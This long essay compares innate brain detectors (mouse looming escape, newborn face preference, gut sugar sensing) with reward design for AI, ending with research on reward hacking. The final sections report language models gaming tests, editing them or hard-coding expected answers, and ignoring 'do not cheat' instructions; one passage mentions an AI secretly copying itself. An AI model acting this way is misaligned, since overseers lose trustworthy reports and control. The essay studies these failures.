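In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed a two-part account of face learning, drawing on work with newborn babies and chicks. An innate mechanism, Conspec, turns the newborn's attention towards face-like patterns. A learning mechanism, Conlern, builds detailed knowledge of faces from what the infant then looks at. Conspec affects learning by selecting the examples and doesn't have to grade anything. The equivalent in the warehouse would be a scale that turned the robot's camera towards the shelf whenever the weight changed.

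The model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that Marblestone describes is closer to a learned assessor, because its innate motion detector provides the labels for likely hands. According to a Technion abstract, the model learns from natural videos without human supervision. It can then find hands in still images, where the innate detector is useless because nothing moves. According to Ullman's slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, at this stage it mainly finds hands that are manipulating objects, as one would expect, since the detector had labelled only those hands. The model improves by using both the appearance of hands and their context, such as the rest of the body.

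The same detector provides the training examples for gaze. According to the Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, the program pairs the face it sees when a hand touches an object with the direction of the contact. Slides from CBMM, a research centre based at MIT, describe a test on 700 images of eight people, in which the program was always tested on someone it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy approached that of adults under similar conditions. This is good evidence that a crude detector can train a much more capable one. It doesn't show how the trained detector would behave as part of a reward, because nothing in the program was being optimized to get a high score from it.

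Yann LeCun's 2022 plan for autonomous machine intelligence comes closer to Byrnes's design. It includes a fixed *intrinsic cost*, which measures immediate discomfort, and a trainable *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent uses its world model to look for actions that keep the sum of the two low. The critic resembles the brain's valence predictor, but LeCun's fixed module takes the learned representation of the world as its direct input. The problem of location then returns, because someone has to write a fixed rule for a representation that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes's assessors would translate the learned representation into a form that a fixed rule could use.

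Byrnes's main criticism is that LeCun doesn't explain how to write the drives that would make such a machine safe. LeCun suggests, for instance, that an agent could feel good when it perceives joy in nearby people. To build this, a programmer would need a rule that detects joy and can't be satisfied by photographs of smiling faces. Byrnes also warns that the critic's learned values may conflict with the fixed drives, and that a capable agent might then try to change those drives. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an alcoholic who edits their own reward to agree with their plans by taking disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant.

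### Established findings and hypotheses

Neuroscientists have good evidence that the body's needs change the brain's response to salt. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, tasting salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. It is also fairly well established that rats newly depleted of sodium seek out cues for salt before they have tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments, going back to 1968, that used flavours, places and levers.

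The bank of assessors is still a hypothesis. Byrnes presents the overall picture as his own belief, not a consensus, and has revised its anatomy several times. He places most assessors in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, where he thinks dopamine neurons carry the corrections. He cites Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) as partial support. They found that two genetically distinct groups of amygdala cells respond in different circumstances and connect to different targets. This fits the idea of many small predictors with separate jobs, but it doesn't show that each one learns from its own innate signal. Byrnes says he has no "super-solid evidence either way".

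### Where the combination can fail

An assessor learns whatever predicts its sensor's readings, so if a robot sometimes rests its arm on the shelf, its assessor may learn to detect heavy scale readings rather than boxes. This is close to the difference between the human simulator and the direct translator, with the scale in place of the person. Engineers could reduce the problem by training the assessor only on cases where the arm is clear of the shelf, but they would first have to recognize that the arm can affect the scale.

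Corrections may also be too rare. A commenter on Byrnes's series considered an innate circuit that overrules its assessor for one second a week. The assessor would get real feedback for only one second in about 600,000, so it would have to learn a lot from each correction. Byrnes replied that strong reactions usually last at least five or ten seconds, and that the brain can replay an important event perhaps ten more times over the following day. Replay gives the assessor more practice with the same case, but no information about different ones. Designers also want the events they care about most, such as a robot injuring someone, to be the rarest. Byrnes notes that if an AI secretly copies itself to another computer, a correction afterward comes too late.

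Finally, the reward function needs a rule for when the sensor and the assessor disagree. Byrnes expects the brain to sometimes use something like a weighted average. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward function gives equal weight to the scale and the assessor, and treats a shelf without a scale as a reading of 0.

| Situation | Scale | Assessor | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
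| Arm resting on the shelf | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Box on a shelf without a scale | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0 |

With the average, the robot earns more for leaning on the shelf than for doing the job at a shelf without a scale. Taking the lower number nearly removes the reward for leaning, but it also removes the reward for the box, and rewarding the box was the reason for having an assessor. As with the hidden spider, the rule has to treat a missing reading differently from a reading of zero. The designers could use the assessor alone at shelves without a scale and take the lower number everywhere else. The robot would then earn 0.95 for the box and 0.1 for leaning. But if it found a way to disconnect a scale, its reward at that shelf would depend on the assessor alone.

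## How independent the brain's innate detectors are

A learned assessor depends on the built-in sensor that trains it, and in Byrnes's picture of the brain, those sensors don't rely on anything the animal has learned. Experiments on looming shapes and faces test three separate claims about such detectors. The first is that a detector is innate, meaning that it develops without the animal having to learn about the thing it detects. The second is that it is anatomically separate, meaning that it works without the cortex. The third is that it supplies reward, meaning that its output trains the animal and doesn't only trigger a reaction such as running or looking. The evidence differs a good deal between species.

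| Animal and detector | Innate | Separate from the cortex | Supplies reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, looming shapes | Strong evidence, though experience changes the response | Strong evidence, apart from the shared eyes | Some indirect evidence |
| Chick, face-like patterns | Strong evidence | Unclear, as the known neurons are in the forebrain | Not shown |
| Human newborn, faces | Good evidence | Disputed | Not shown |
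| Macaque, faces | Conflicting evidence | Evidence against it in adults, no test in newborns | Not shown |

### Escape from looming shapes

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a monitor over most of the ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. After the monitor had shown plain grey for ten minutes, a black disc appeared above the mouse. In 250 milliseconds it grew from about the apparent width of a thumb at arm's length to that of a spread hand, and the display repeated this 15 times. None of the ten mice had seen the display before, but most ran to the nest and the others froze. Three started running within 250 milliseconds, while the disc was still growing.

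Closely related displays had much less effect. No mouse fled within a second from a growing white disc, a shrinking white disc or a disc that darkened without growing. A growing black disc below the floor caused no escapes at all. A disc that grew ten times more slowly than the most effective one didn't work either. So the mice reacted to a particular combination of darkness, growth and position, which is about what one would expect of a detector for birds of prey.

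Later experiments found similar reactions in larger groups. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (2018), Shang, Chen and colleagues showed a growing disc to 58 male mice that had never seen one. Forty-four ran and then froze, and 14 only froze. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023), mice escaped in 42 of 56 trials when the disc was overhead. When it was at the side, they escaped in 36 of 68 trials and took about four times as long to react.

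Escape seems to depend on a short route through the midbrain. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (2019) describes direct connections from the retina to the superior colliculus, and from there to the periaqueductal grey, another midbrain area, which starts the escape. Stempel, Evans and colleagues report in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (2024) that neurons in the periaqueductal grey determine whether a mouse runs and how vigorously. *The sifting of visual information in the superior colliculus* cites 2018 experiments by Evans and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues as evidence that the visual signal comes from the colliculus, not from the route through the thalamus and cortex. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (2016) notes that damage to the colliculus also impairs these defensive reactions.

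Shang and colleagues used tetanus toxin to block the output of one type of collicular neuron. Of the 27 treated mice, 17 still ran and 10 only froze, while of the 27 control mice, 19 ran and 8 only froze. But the treated mice ran more slowly and stayed less still when they froze. Shang and colleagues call these neurons essential, which seems too strong because most of the treated mice still ran. Other cells may carry part of the signal, or the toxin may have missed some of the neurons it targeted.

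Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014), in *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses*, found that the mouse's visual cortex changes how strongly neurons in the colliculus respond to looming, but not how selective they are. The prefrontal cortex can also affect when a mouse flees. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* (2024), mice that had received an electric shock they couldn't escape kept a greater distance from threats long afterwards.

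Some of the selectivity arises before the signal reaches the brain. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a cell in the mouse retina that responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of movement. This part of the detector is in the eye, which sends signals to both the colliculus and the cortex.

### What experience changes

Yilmaz and Meister's mice were 8 to 12 weeks old and had grown up with ordinary vision. Their behaviour shows that a mouse doesn't need practice with looming shapes, but the detector might still need some visual experience to develop.

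Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested younger animals. At 16 days old, a few days after their eyes open, 11 of 12 mice did not escape, although some froze or suddenly sped up. Mice escaped in 18 per cent of trials at 21 days, 66 per cent at 28 days and roughly half from then on. Mice kept in darkness between 21 and 28 days escaped in only 22 per cent of trials at 28 days, compared with 54 per cent for mice kept in the same kind of box with normal lighting. The mice kept in darkness froze more often, at 30 per cent compared with 8 per cent.

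The mice from the dark box moved normally and found the shelter as often as the others. Narushima and colleagues conclude that these mice still recognised the threat, and that the week of darkness had changed whether they ran or froze. This is consistent with an innate detector whose response can be adjusted. The experiment isn't a complete test, because the mice had already been able to see for about a week when the darkness began.

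Ordinary housing may have a similar effect. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory during the study, and found that mice housed at Harvard always ran, while some of those housed at Caltech froze. Repetition also had an effect in *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* (2026), where 130 passes of a small dark disc within nine minutes suppressed the mice's tendency to freeze at it. If the detector's own response weakens, rather than a later step between detection and action, an assessor trained on the detector would learn from a signal that fades with repetition even when the stimulus stays the same.

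### Faces at hatching and at birth

Chicks offer the most direct test of whether a face detector is innate, because experimenters can test them before they have seen a face. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) reports that tortoises and newly hatched chicks prefer face-like patterns. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which chicks reared in the dark preferred schematic faces and photographs of human faces.

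Kobylkov and Vallortigara also recorded from neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face. The neurons responded strongly to a simple pattern of facial features, and much less when the pattern was upside down or asymmetrical. Turning a pattern upside down doesn't change its brightness or amount of detail, so the neurons must respond to the arrangement of the features.

This is strong evidence for an innate detector, but it doesn't show that the detector is where Byrnes's account would put it. The neurons are in a higher association area of the forebrain, not in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the colliculus. Their activity distinguished the face-like pattern soon after it appeared, so Kobylkov and Vallortigara suspect that the signal starts at an earlier stage, perhaps in the amygdala, but nobody has located the source yet.

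Human babies prefer to look at face-like patterns within minutes of birth, according to experiments that Kobylkov and Vallortigara review, and there is some evidence of the same preference in the womb. The preference isn't large. In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) showed 130 newborns, on average 33 hours old, a video of a smiling woman beside one of swinging pendulum balls. The babies spent 54.75 per cent of their looking time on the face (58.5 per cent for girls and 51.2 per cent for boys). The two videos also differed in contrast, colour and kind of movement, so something other than the face may have attracted the babies.

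Thirty-three hours may also be long enough to learn about faces. Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, recorded brain activity in babies about five hours old, after asking hospital staff to keep their faces at a distance where possible. The babies saw one woman's face for a minute. Afterwards, their brains responded differently to her face than to new ones. Only 11 babies gave usable recordings, but if the result holds up, newborns learn faces quickly enough that experience could explain part of a preference on the second day. A preference in the first few minutes after birth is harder to explain this way.

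Some researchers think newborns simply prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that neither chicks nor human newborns show a general preference for top-heavy patterns, and that explaining the results would take several such biases together. The distinction matters little for a built-in sensor, because a set of innate filters that usually picks out faces would do the same job as a dedicated face detector.

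Researchers disagree more about where the newborn's detector is. Buiatti and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old and found a response specific to face-like patterns. They estimated that part of this response came from the cortex. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* (2020) names the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces in adults, among the cortical areas involved.

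This is evidence against a detector that is entirely in the midbrain, but it isn't conclusive. Scalp recordings locate a source only approximately and, as Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out, the cortex might be passing on a signal from a deeper structure. Other work also suggests that the newborn cortex is fairly well prepared for faces. The National Eye Institute's *Earliest look at newborns' visual cortex* (2020) describes scans in which the brains of babies as young as six days already appear organised for seeing faces and places. According to *Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth* (2025), structures below the cortex are unlikely to account for all of newborns' abilities with faces.

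An experiment may find no face response in a young baby's cortex because of the pictures it uses. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, flashed six images a second at infants aged two to six months. Those under four months showed a face-specific response only to a new set of pictures with larger, brighter subjects and smoother backgrounds. This weakens the argument that the midbrain must be responsible because the young cortex can't yet respond to faces.

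### Monkeys raised without faces

Experimenters have also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, with conflicting results. Le and colleagues cite work by Sackett and by Sugita in which such monkeys reacted more strongly to pictures of monkeys and human faces than to objects. Kobylkov and Vallortigara discuss a later brain-imaging experiment in which juvenile monkeys raised without faces had not developed the cortical areas that normally specialise in them, and showed no interest in faces. The experimenters took this as evidence that looking at faces isn't innate.

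Kobylkov and Vallortigara draw a different conclusion from the same experiment. They argue that the normally raised monkeys looked at faces before their cortical face areas had appeared, so something other than those areas must have attracted them. They add that long deprivation may have disrupted an innate system that would otherwise have worked. The experiment shows that the cortical areas need experience, as Byrnes would expect. But if an innate detector stops working when the animal never uses it, it is less robust than his account suggests.

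A rival theory assumes no innate face detector. Monkeys are born with a map of the visual field in the brain, and faces usually fall in the centre of view. The neurons for that part of the map may happen to respond well to curved shapes and other simple properties of faces, so the region specialises in faces through experience alone. Kobylkov and Vallortigara object that the theory doesn't explain why those neurons respond well to these properties, unless evolution shaped them for important things like faces.

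Macaques' responses to snakes may be better evidence of innate vision. Soares, Maior and colleagues (2017) report in *Fast Detector/First Responder* that laboratory-reared macaques that had never seen a snake still found snakes faster than harmless things in a search task.

### A fast face signal that passes through the cortex

Neurons in the macaque's superior colliculus respond to faces. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) compared responses to photographs, drawings and simple patterns. Three dark blobs on a bright oval produced the quickest responses, and blurring the images made no difference.

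Le and colleagues then showed two adult monkeys line drawings with the facial features either in their proper places or scrambled. Collicular neurons responded faster and more strongly to the face-like drawings, and those covering the centre of view distinguished face-like from scrambled drawings within 50 milliseconds. However, the neurons responded as well to upside-down faces as to upright ones, so Kobylkov and Vallortigara think it premature to call the responses face-specific. The monkeys had also trained on a matching task with such drawings until they were 96 per cent correct, so this kind of drawing was already familiar to them.

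Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024) ran a more careful comparison in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*. They showed two adult macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Across 222 neurons in the superior colliculus, a preference for faces appeared about 40 milliseconds after the picture did, whereas face areas in the temporal cortex typically take 80 to 100 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds, a classifier could use the neurons' activity to tell faces from other pictures with 80 per cent accuracy (chance is 50 per cent). In this early period it could also tell upright faces from inverted ones, but with only 59 per cent accuracy.

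When Yu and colleagues temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the main relay from the retina to the visual cortex, visual responses almost disappeared in the 114 neurons they tested, including the earliest responses to faces. The monkeys failed to look at targets in the affected part of their view 90 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before. Researchers had often taken the speed of these responses as a sign that the signal bypasses the cortex and travels straight from the retina to the colliculus, but a direct signal should have survived the silencing.

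In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024) found the same in 182 neurons with a wider range of displays, including looming ones. The collicular neurons still fired when the monkeys moved their eyes, so silencing the relay had removed their visual input rather than stopped them from working altogether.

Mice and macaques therefore seem to differ considerably. In mice, the cortex changes how strongly the colliculus responds to looming, whereas in macaques the colliculus hardly responds to anything without the relay to the cortex. Only about 10 per cent of a macaque's retinal output goes to the colliculus. Humans are primates too, so mice, which provide Byrnes's best evidence, may be a poor guide to the human brain here.

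The results are harder to reconcile with blindsight. Le and colleagues describe one patient with damage to the visual cortex who could distinguish normal faces from faces with rearranged features. Soares and colleagues explain such abilities by a route from the colliculus through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, to the amygdala, but acknowledge that nobody has confirmed the whole route in primates by tracing the connections. Both sets of observations could be right. After damage to the visual cortex, some of the LGN can still work and the brain has time to reorganise, but neither is true when an experimenter silences the LGN for a single session.

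### Why the macaque result leaves the question open

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the colliculus in adult macaques detects faces through its own direct connection from the eye. They leave open whether the face detector is innate. The monkeys had years of experience with faces, which might have created the preference for them. Newborn monkeys might equally have an innate preference that uses the direct connection at first and depends on the cortex later. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the experiments, says in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* that the same result in newborn monkeys "would settle this developmental debate".

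The part of the cortex that the signal passes through also matters. The LGN mainly supplies the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges at particular places. The colliculus responds before the areas that learn to recognise faces, which are several stages later, in the temporal cortex. Yu and colleagues built a model from edge filters like those of the primary visual cortex and trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier told faces from other pictures about 80 per cent of the time but was poor at telling the other categories apart, much like the colliculus in its first response. A similar model of the LGN did much worse.

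A simple rule applied to the edges in a picture can find faces without any learned concept of a face. But Yu and colleagues fitted the rule to labelled pictures, and in a monkey, either genes or years of looking at faces could have set the rule.

The adult colliculus also responds to differences in facial expression. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026, *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*) again found the face preference, in about half of visually responsive neurons. *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, another 2026 report by the same team, describes one group of neurons with a fast preference for threatening expressions and another with a slower preference for fearful ones. Such signals would be useful to an innate system for judging social situations, but here too nobody has shown that they exist before experience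 with faces.

Byrnes's argument from unknown neuron locations requires a detector whose inputs genes can specify in advance. The primary visual cortex might meet this requirement, because monkeys have a map of the visual field from birth. But Byrnes thinks the visual cortex learns from scratch, and visual experience does affect how it matures.

The warehouse equivalent would be a judge that applies its own fixed rule to the output of the first few layers of the robot's vision network. It wouldn't depend on the robot's concept of a box, but its readings would stay stable only if the designers froze those layers.

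### Reflex, attention or reward

Running, freezing and looking are immediate reactions, and a detector could trigger all of them without training the animal. A reward, by contrast, changes what the animal does next time.

In rats, the anatomy would allow the colliculus to supply rewards. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes how the part of the colliculus that handles approach sends connections to dopamine neurons, which are important in learning from reward. The part that handles escape seems to lack this connection, but the periaqueductal grey and another brainstem area may supply the missing signals. In mice, the neurons that Shang and colleagues studied also connect to a part of the thalamus that projects to the amygdala, one of the places where Byrnes locates learned assessors.

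Such connections show only that a training signal could get through. There is some evidence that visual threats do have lasting effects on mice. When Narushima and colleagues showed looming discs to mice just after their week of darkness, the mice escaped more often when tested again a week later. But this was a change in how they reacted to looming itself, whereas a punishment should also make them avoid whatever came before it. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* (2025), which also tested mice with looming discs, finds that a circuit from the insular cortex is crucial for learning fear without pain. If looming trains mice through that circuit, the training signal may depend on the cortex even if the detector is separate from it.

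A stronger test would give mice a choice of two tunnels, one of which always led to a looming disc. If they learned to avoid that tunnel, and silencing the colliculus during training prevented the learning, the detector would be supplying a negative reward.

Most of the evidence on faces concerns where babies and monkeys look. Even without any reward, looking can help an animal learn by giving it more examples, as in Morton and Johnson's two-process theory. Richard Krauzlis, the senior researcher on the macaque experiments, similarly suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024) that the collicular circuit may drive the development of the brain's more advanced face recognition. According to *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* (2026), newly hatched chicks walk towards a screen showing two hens approaching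 each other and stay near it, in preference to one showing hens back to back. This could be because the sight is rewarding, but an innate tendency to approach would produce the same behaviour. To demonstrate reward, researchers would need to show that chicks or babies learn a new action because it makes a face appear.

The evidence for innate reward is much better for taste, because of the experiments on salt-deprived rats. Taste also has its own receptors on the tongue, which respond directly to chemicals in food. In this respect, the scale under the warehouse shelf is more like a tongue than like the colliculus, which has to detect faces and predators using the same input from the eyes as the rest of the brain.

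## How simple sensors are fooled, in animals and in AI training

The tongue has separate receptors, but saccharin still fools them because it tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Simple sensors generally have this weakness because they respond to a cue that usually comes with something important, and the cue sometimes appears without it.

### Red spots and loud chicks

Gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. For the begging tests in *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, researchers kept a one-day-old yellow-legged gull chick under a cloth until it was calm, then played three recordings of the call parents make when they bring food. They then removed the cloth and nodded a dummy gull's head in front of the chick. Chicks beg from these dummies as they would from a parent.

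Animals can respond more strongly to a dummy than to the real thing. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen's classic experiments, in which herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a false bill with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one, and adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong colour. Biologists call these exaggerated signals *supernormal stimuli*. The small jellyfish *Olindias formosus* seems to use them to hunt, since juvenile rockfish reacted strongly and aggressively to its fluorescent lures.

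Exaggeration probably works because natural selection tests a detector only on things that occur in nature. If every real bill has a spot of about the same red, a chick that pecks at the reddest thing in view gets as much food as a chick with a more exact rule, so selection doesn't favour the exact rule. The chicks behave differently only when an experimenter presents a redder spot. Similarly, a warehouse robot whose reward rose with the scale's reading could get more reward by shelving something very heavy, such as an anvil.

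Cuckoos exploit such gaps. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick throws out the host's own eggs or young. The chick needs about as much food as a whole brood of host chicks. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports that the begging calls of a one-week-old cuckoo can be as loud as those of a whole host brood combined.

In 1998 Davies, Kilner and Noble tested how much the call contributes. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as big as a cuckoo, into the nests of reed warblers. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, so size alone wasn't enough. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo calls, they brought such a chick as much food as they bring a cuckoo. According to the summary of this finding in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the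 Parental Care*, one cuckoo stimulates its foster parents as much as a full brood of warblers does. But exaggerated calls don't work on every bird, and in an uncommon host they reduced parental care.

The great spotted cuckoo, which magpies raise, can also get food from birds that never had it in their nest. Researchers moved fledgling cuckoos far from their foster parents' territories, and the birds survived well. In a separate experiment, 43 per cent of the feedings researchers saw came from magpies other than the foster parents. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* notes that adult birds frequently attack unrelated young that beg from them, so the cuckoos were getting past a defence.

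Danger detectors have the same weakness. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, played recordings to two populations of oriental reed warblers. The warblers left their nests more often when they heard the calls of female cuckoos, which may mimic a sparrowhawk, a danger to warblers, than when they heard male cuckoos or doves. A warbler that leaves in response to the female's call exposes its nest to the cuckoo, which threatens the nest but not the warbler itself.

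### A second sensor in the gut

*Learning of food preferences* describes experiments, published in 2020, in which Tan and colleagues gave mice a choice of two bottles for 48 hours, one containing glucose and the other the artificial sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank similar amounts of each at first, but by the end they strongly preferred the glucose.

A preference that takes two days to appear is hard to explain by taste. Tan and colleagues traced it to the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. Glucose put directly into the intestine activated a particular group of brainstem neurons, but the sweetener didn't. Cutting the vagus in the neck blocked the response. When the researchers silenced this pathway, the mice no longer developed a preference for sugar but were still attracted to sweetness, according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*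 notes that mice without sweet taste receptors still come to prefer sugar. Together, these findings are good evidence for two sensors that work separately.

Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, looked for the sensor. They ran solutions through the first part of the small intestine of anaesthetised mice, bypassing the tongue and stomach, and recorded from the vagus nerve. The nerve responded to both sugars and sweeteners, but the cells in the gut lining that connect to it use glutamate to signal sugar and a different chemical messenger to signal sweetener. Silencing these cells with light, or blocking the glutamate signal, removed the preference that mice had learned for sucrose over the sweetener sucralose.

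The two teams don't fully agree, since Tan and colleagues found no response to sweeteners in the vagal neurons they recorded. In some older experiments, rodents still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus below the diaphragm. So the signal's route is uncertain, though it's clearer that something past the mouth distinguishes sugar from sweetener. It's also unclear how much of this applies to people. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the animal experiments don't establish what determines children's food choices.

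The gut sensor also responds to a cue. It depends on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into cells. SGLT1 accepts some molecules that the body can't use for energy, such as MDG, a modified form of glucose. The sensor doesn't detect fructose, which does supply energy.

| Substance | Supplies energy | Activates the gut's sugar pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes |
| Acesulfame K | No | No, in the experiments of Tan and colleagues |
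| MDG | No | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | No |

Mice came to prefer MDG to acesulfame K much as they came to prefer glucose. So the second sensor, SGLT1, can be fooled too, but it still helps because it makes different mistakes from the tongue. A molecule that fits the tongue's sweet receptor usually won't fit SGLT1, unless someone chooses it for that purpose. A camera and a scale in the warehouse would complement each other in the same way.

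The gut pathway gives sugar extra value but doesn't cancel the tongue's attraction to sweetness, so a mouse with nothing else sweet to drink may keep drinking sweetener. A designer who wanted a second sensor to veto a false reward would have to build that in.

### Hunger neurons and the sight of food

The brain can also act provisionally on a quick signal, then use a slower one to confirm it. AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus, become more active when an animal hasn't eaten. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* explains that stimulating them makes mice eat intensely. Researchers used to think these neurons mainly followed hormones in the blood, and so quietened gradually as a meal raised the body's energy supply.

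In 2015 Chen, Knight and colleagues recorded from the neurons through an optical fibre while mice moved freely. The activity changed almost as soon as a hungry mouse detected food, before it had eaten any, so the neurons were responding to an expected meal. *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* attributes the effect largely to smell and to what the mouse remembers about the food.

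The sight of food quiets a mouse's AgRP neurons only briefly, as *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* notes. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* explains that the neurons stay quiet only if feedback from the gut follows, so a mouse can't satisfy its hunger just by looking at food. Su, Alhadeff and Betley showed in 2017 that the lasting drop in activity depends on calories and grows with their number. They also found that one experience of a food's nutritional value was enough to train the quick response to it.

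That last result fits Byrnes's account of learned assessors, but it concerns only one group of neurons, so it doesn't show that the brain has hundreds of such predictors. Engineers could copy the mechanism in the warehouse by giving the robot a provisional point when its camera detects a box and taking the point back if the scale shows no extra weight ten seconds later.

### From a robot claw to software tests

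In a well-known 2017 case, a simulated robot claw was trained to grasp a ball, and a person judged its attempts from video. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, so that on screen it seemed to be holding it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this among the early cases in which programs found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. A touch sensor in the claw or a camera at the side would have shown that the claw wasn't holding the ball.

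Automated tests now play a similar role for language models that write software. A test runs the program on a few inputs and checks the outputs. Like the scale, it is simple, fixed and separate from the learner, and it measures something that normally accompanies success. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer the test expects. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking* or cheating. During an evaluation, however, the model receives no reward, so researchers are measuring a habit it formed in training.

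In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR detected cheating by OpenAI's o3 in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, and METR suggests that this made the function easier to get around and also drew the model's attention to the possibility. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, which may account for some of the difference.

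Unlike the claw, o3 could often identify what its designers wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 runs with the original instructions, and at the same rate when METR added "Please do not cheat".

It is often hard to tell whether a model that passes a programming task's tests has done the task as described. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this doubt by altering the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function that checks for prime numbers to reject 7. They instructed the models to follow the description over the tests, so any pass meant that a model had broken its instructions.

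GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks from real software projects when the tests contained one wrong expected value, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems, contradictory tests | From 92% to 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects, contradictory tests | From 66% to 54% |
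| An option to stop and call for a human | Software projects, contradictory tests | From 54% to 9% |
| Hiding the tests | Software projects | To nearly zero |

Hiding the tests made models do worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved their performance on those versions. This restriction worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but less well against OpenAI's models, which used a wider range of methods. Read-only access stops a model from editing a test, but it doesn't stop the model from writing a program that produces the wrong answer the test expects.

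In cybersecurity tests the sensor is usually even simpler, since the scorer checks only whether the model has found the flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined the runs of 22 models on 23 such tasks. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

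A sensor with this many false readings can stop giving useful measurements. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

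### Whether newer models cheat less

The evidence on whether newer models cheat less is mixed. In ImpossibleBench, the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's models showed a smaller improvement. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup.

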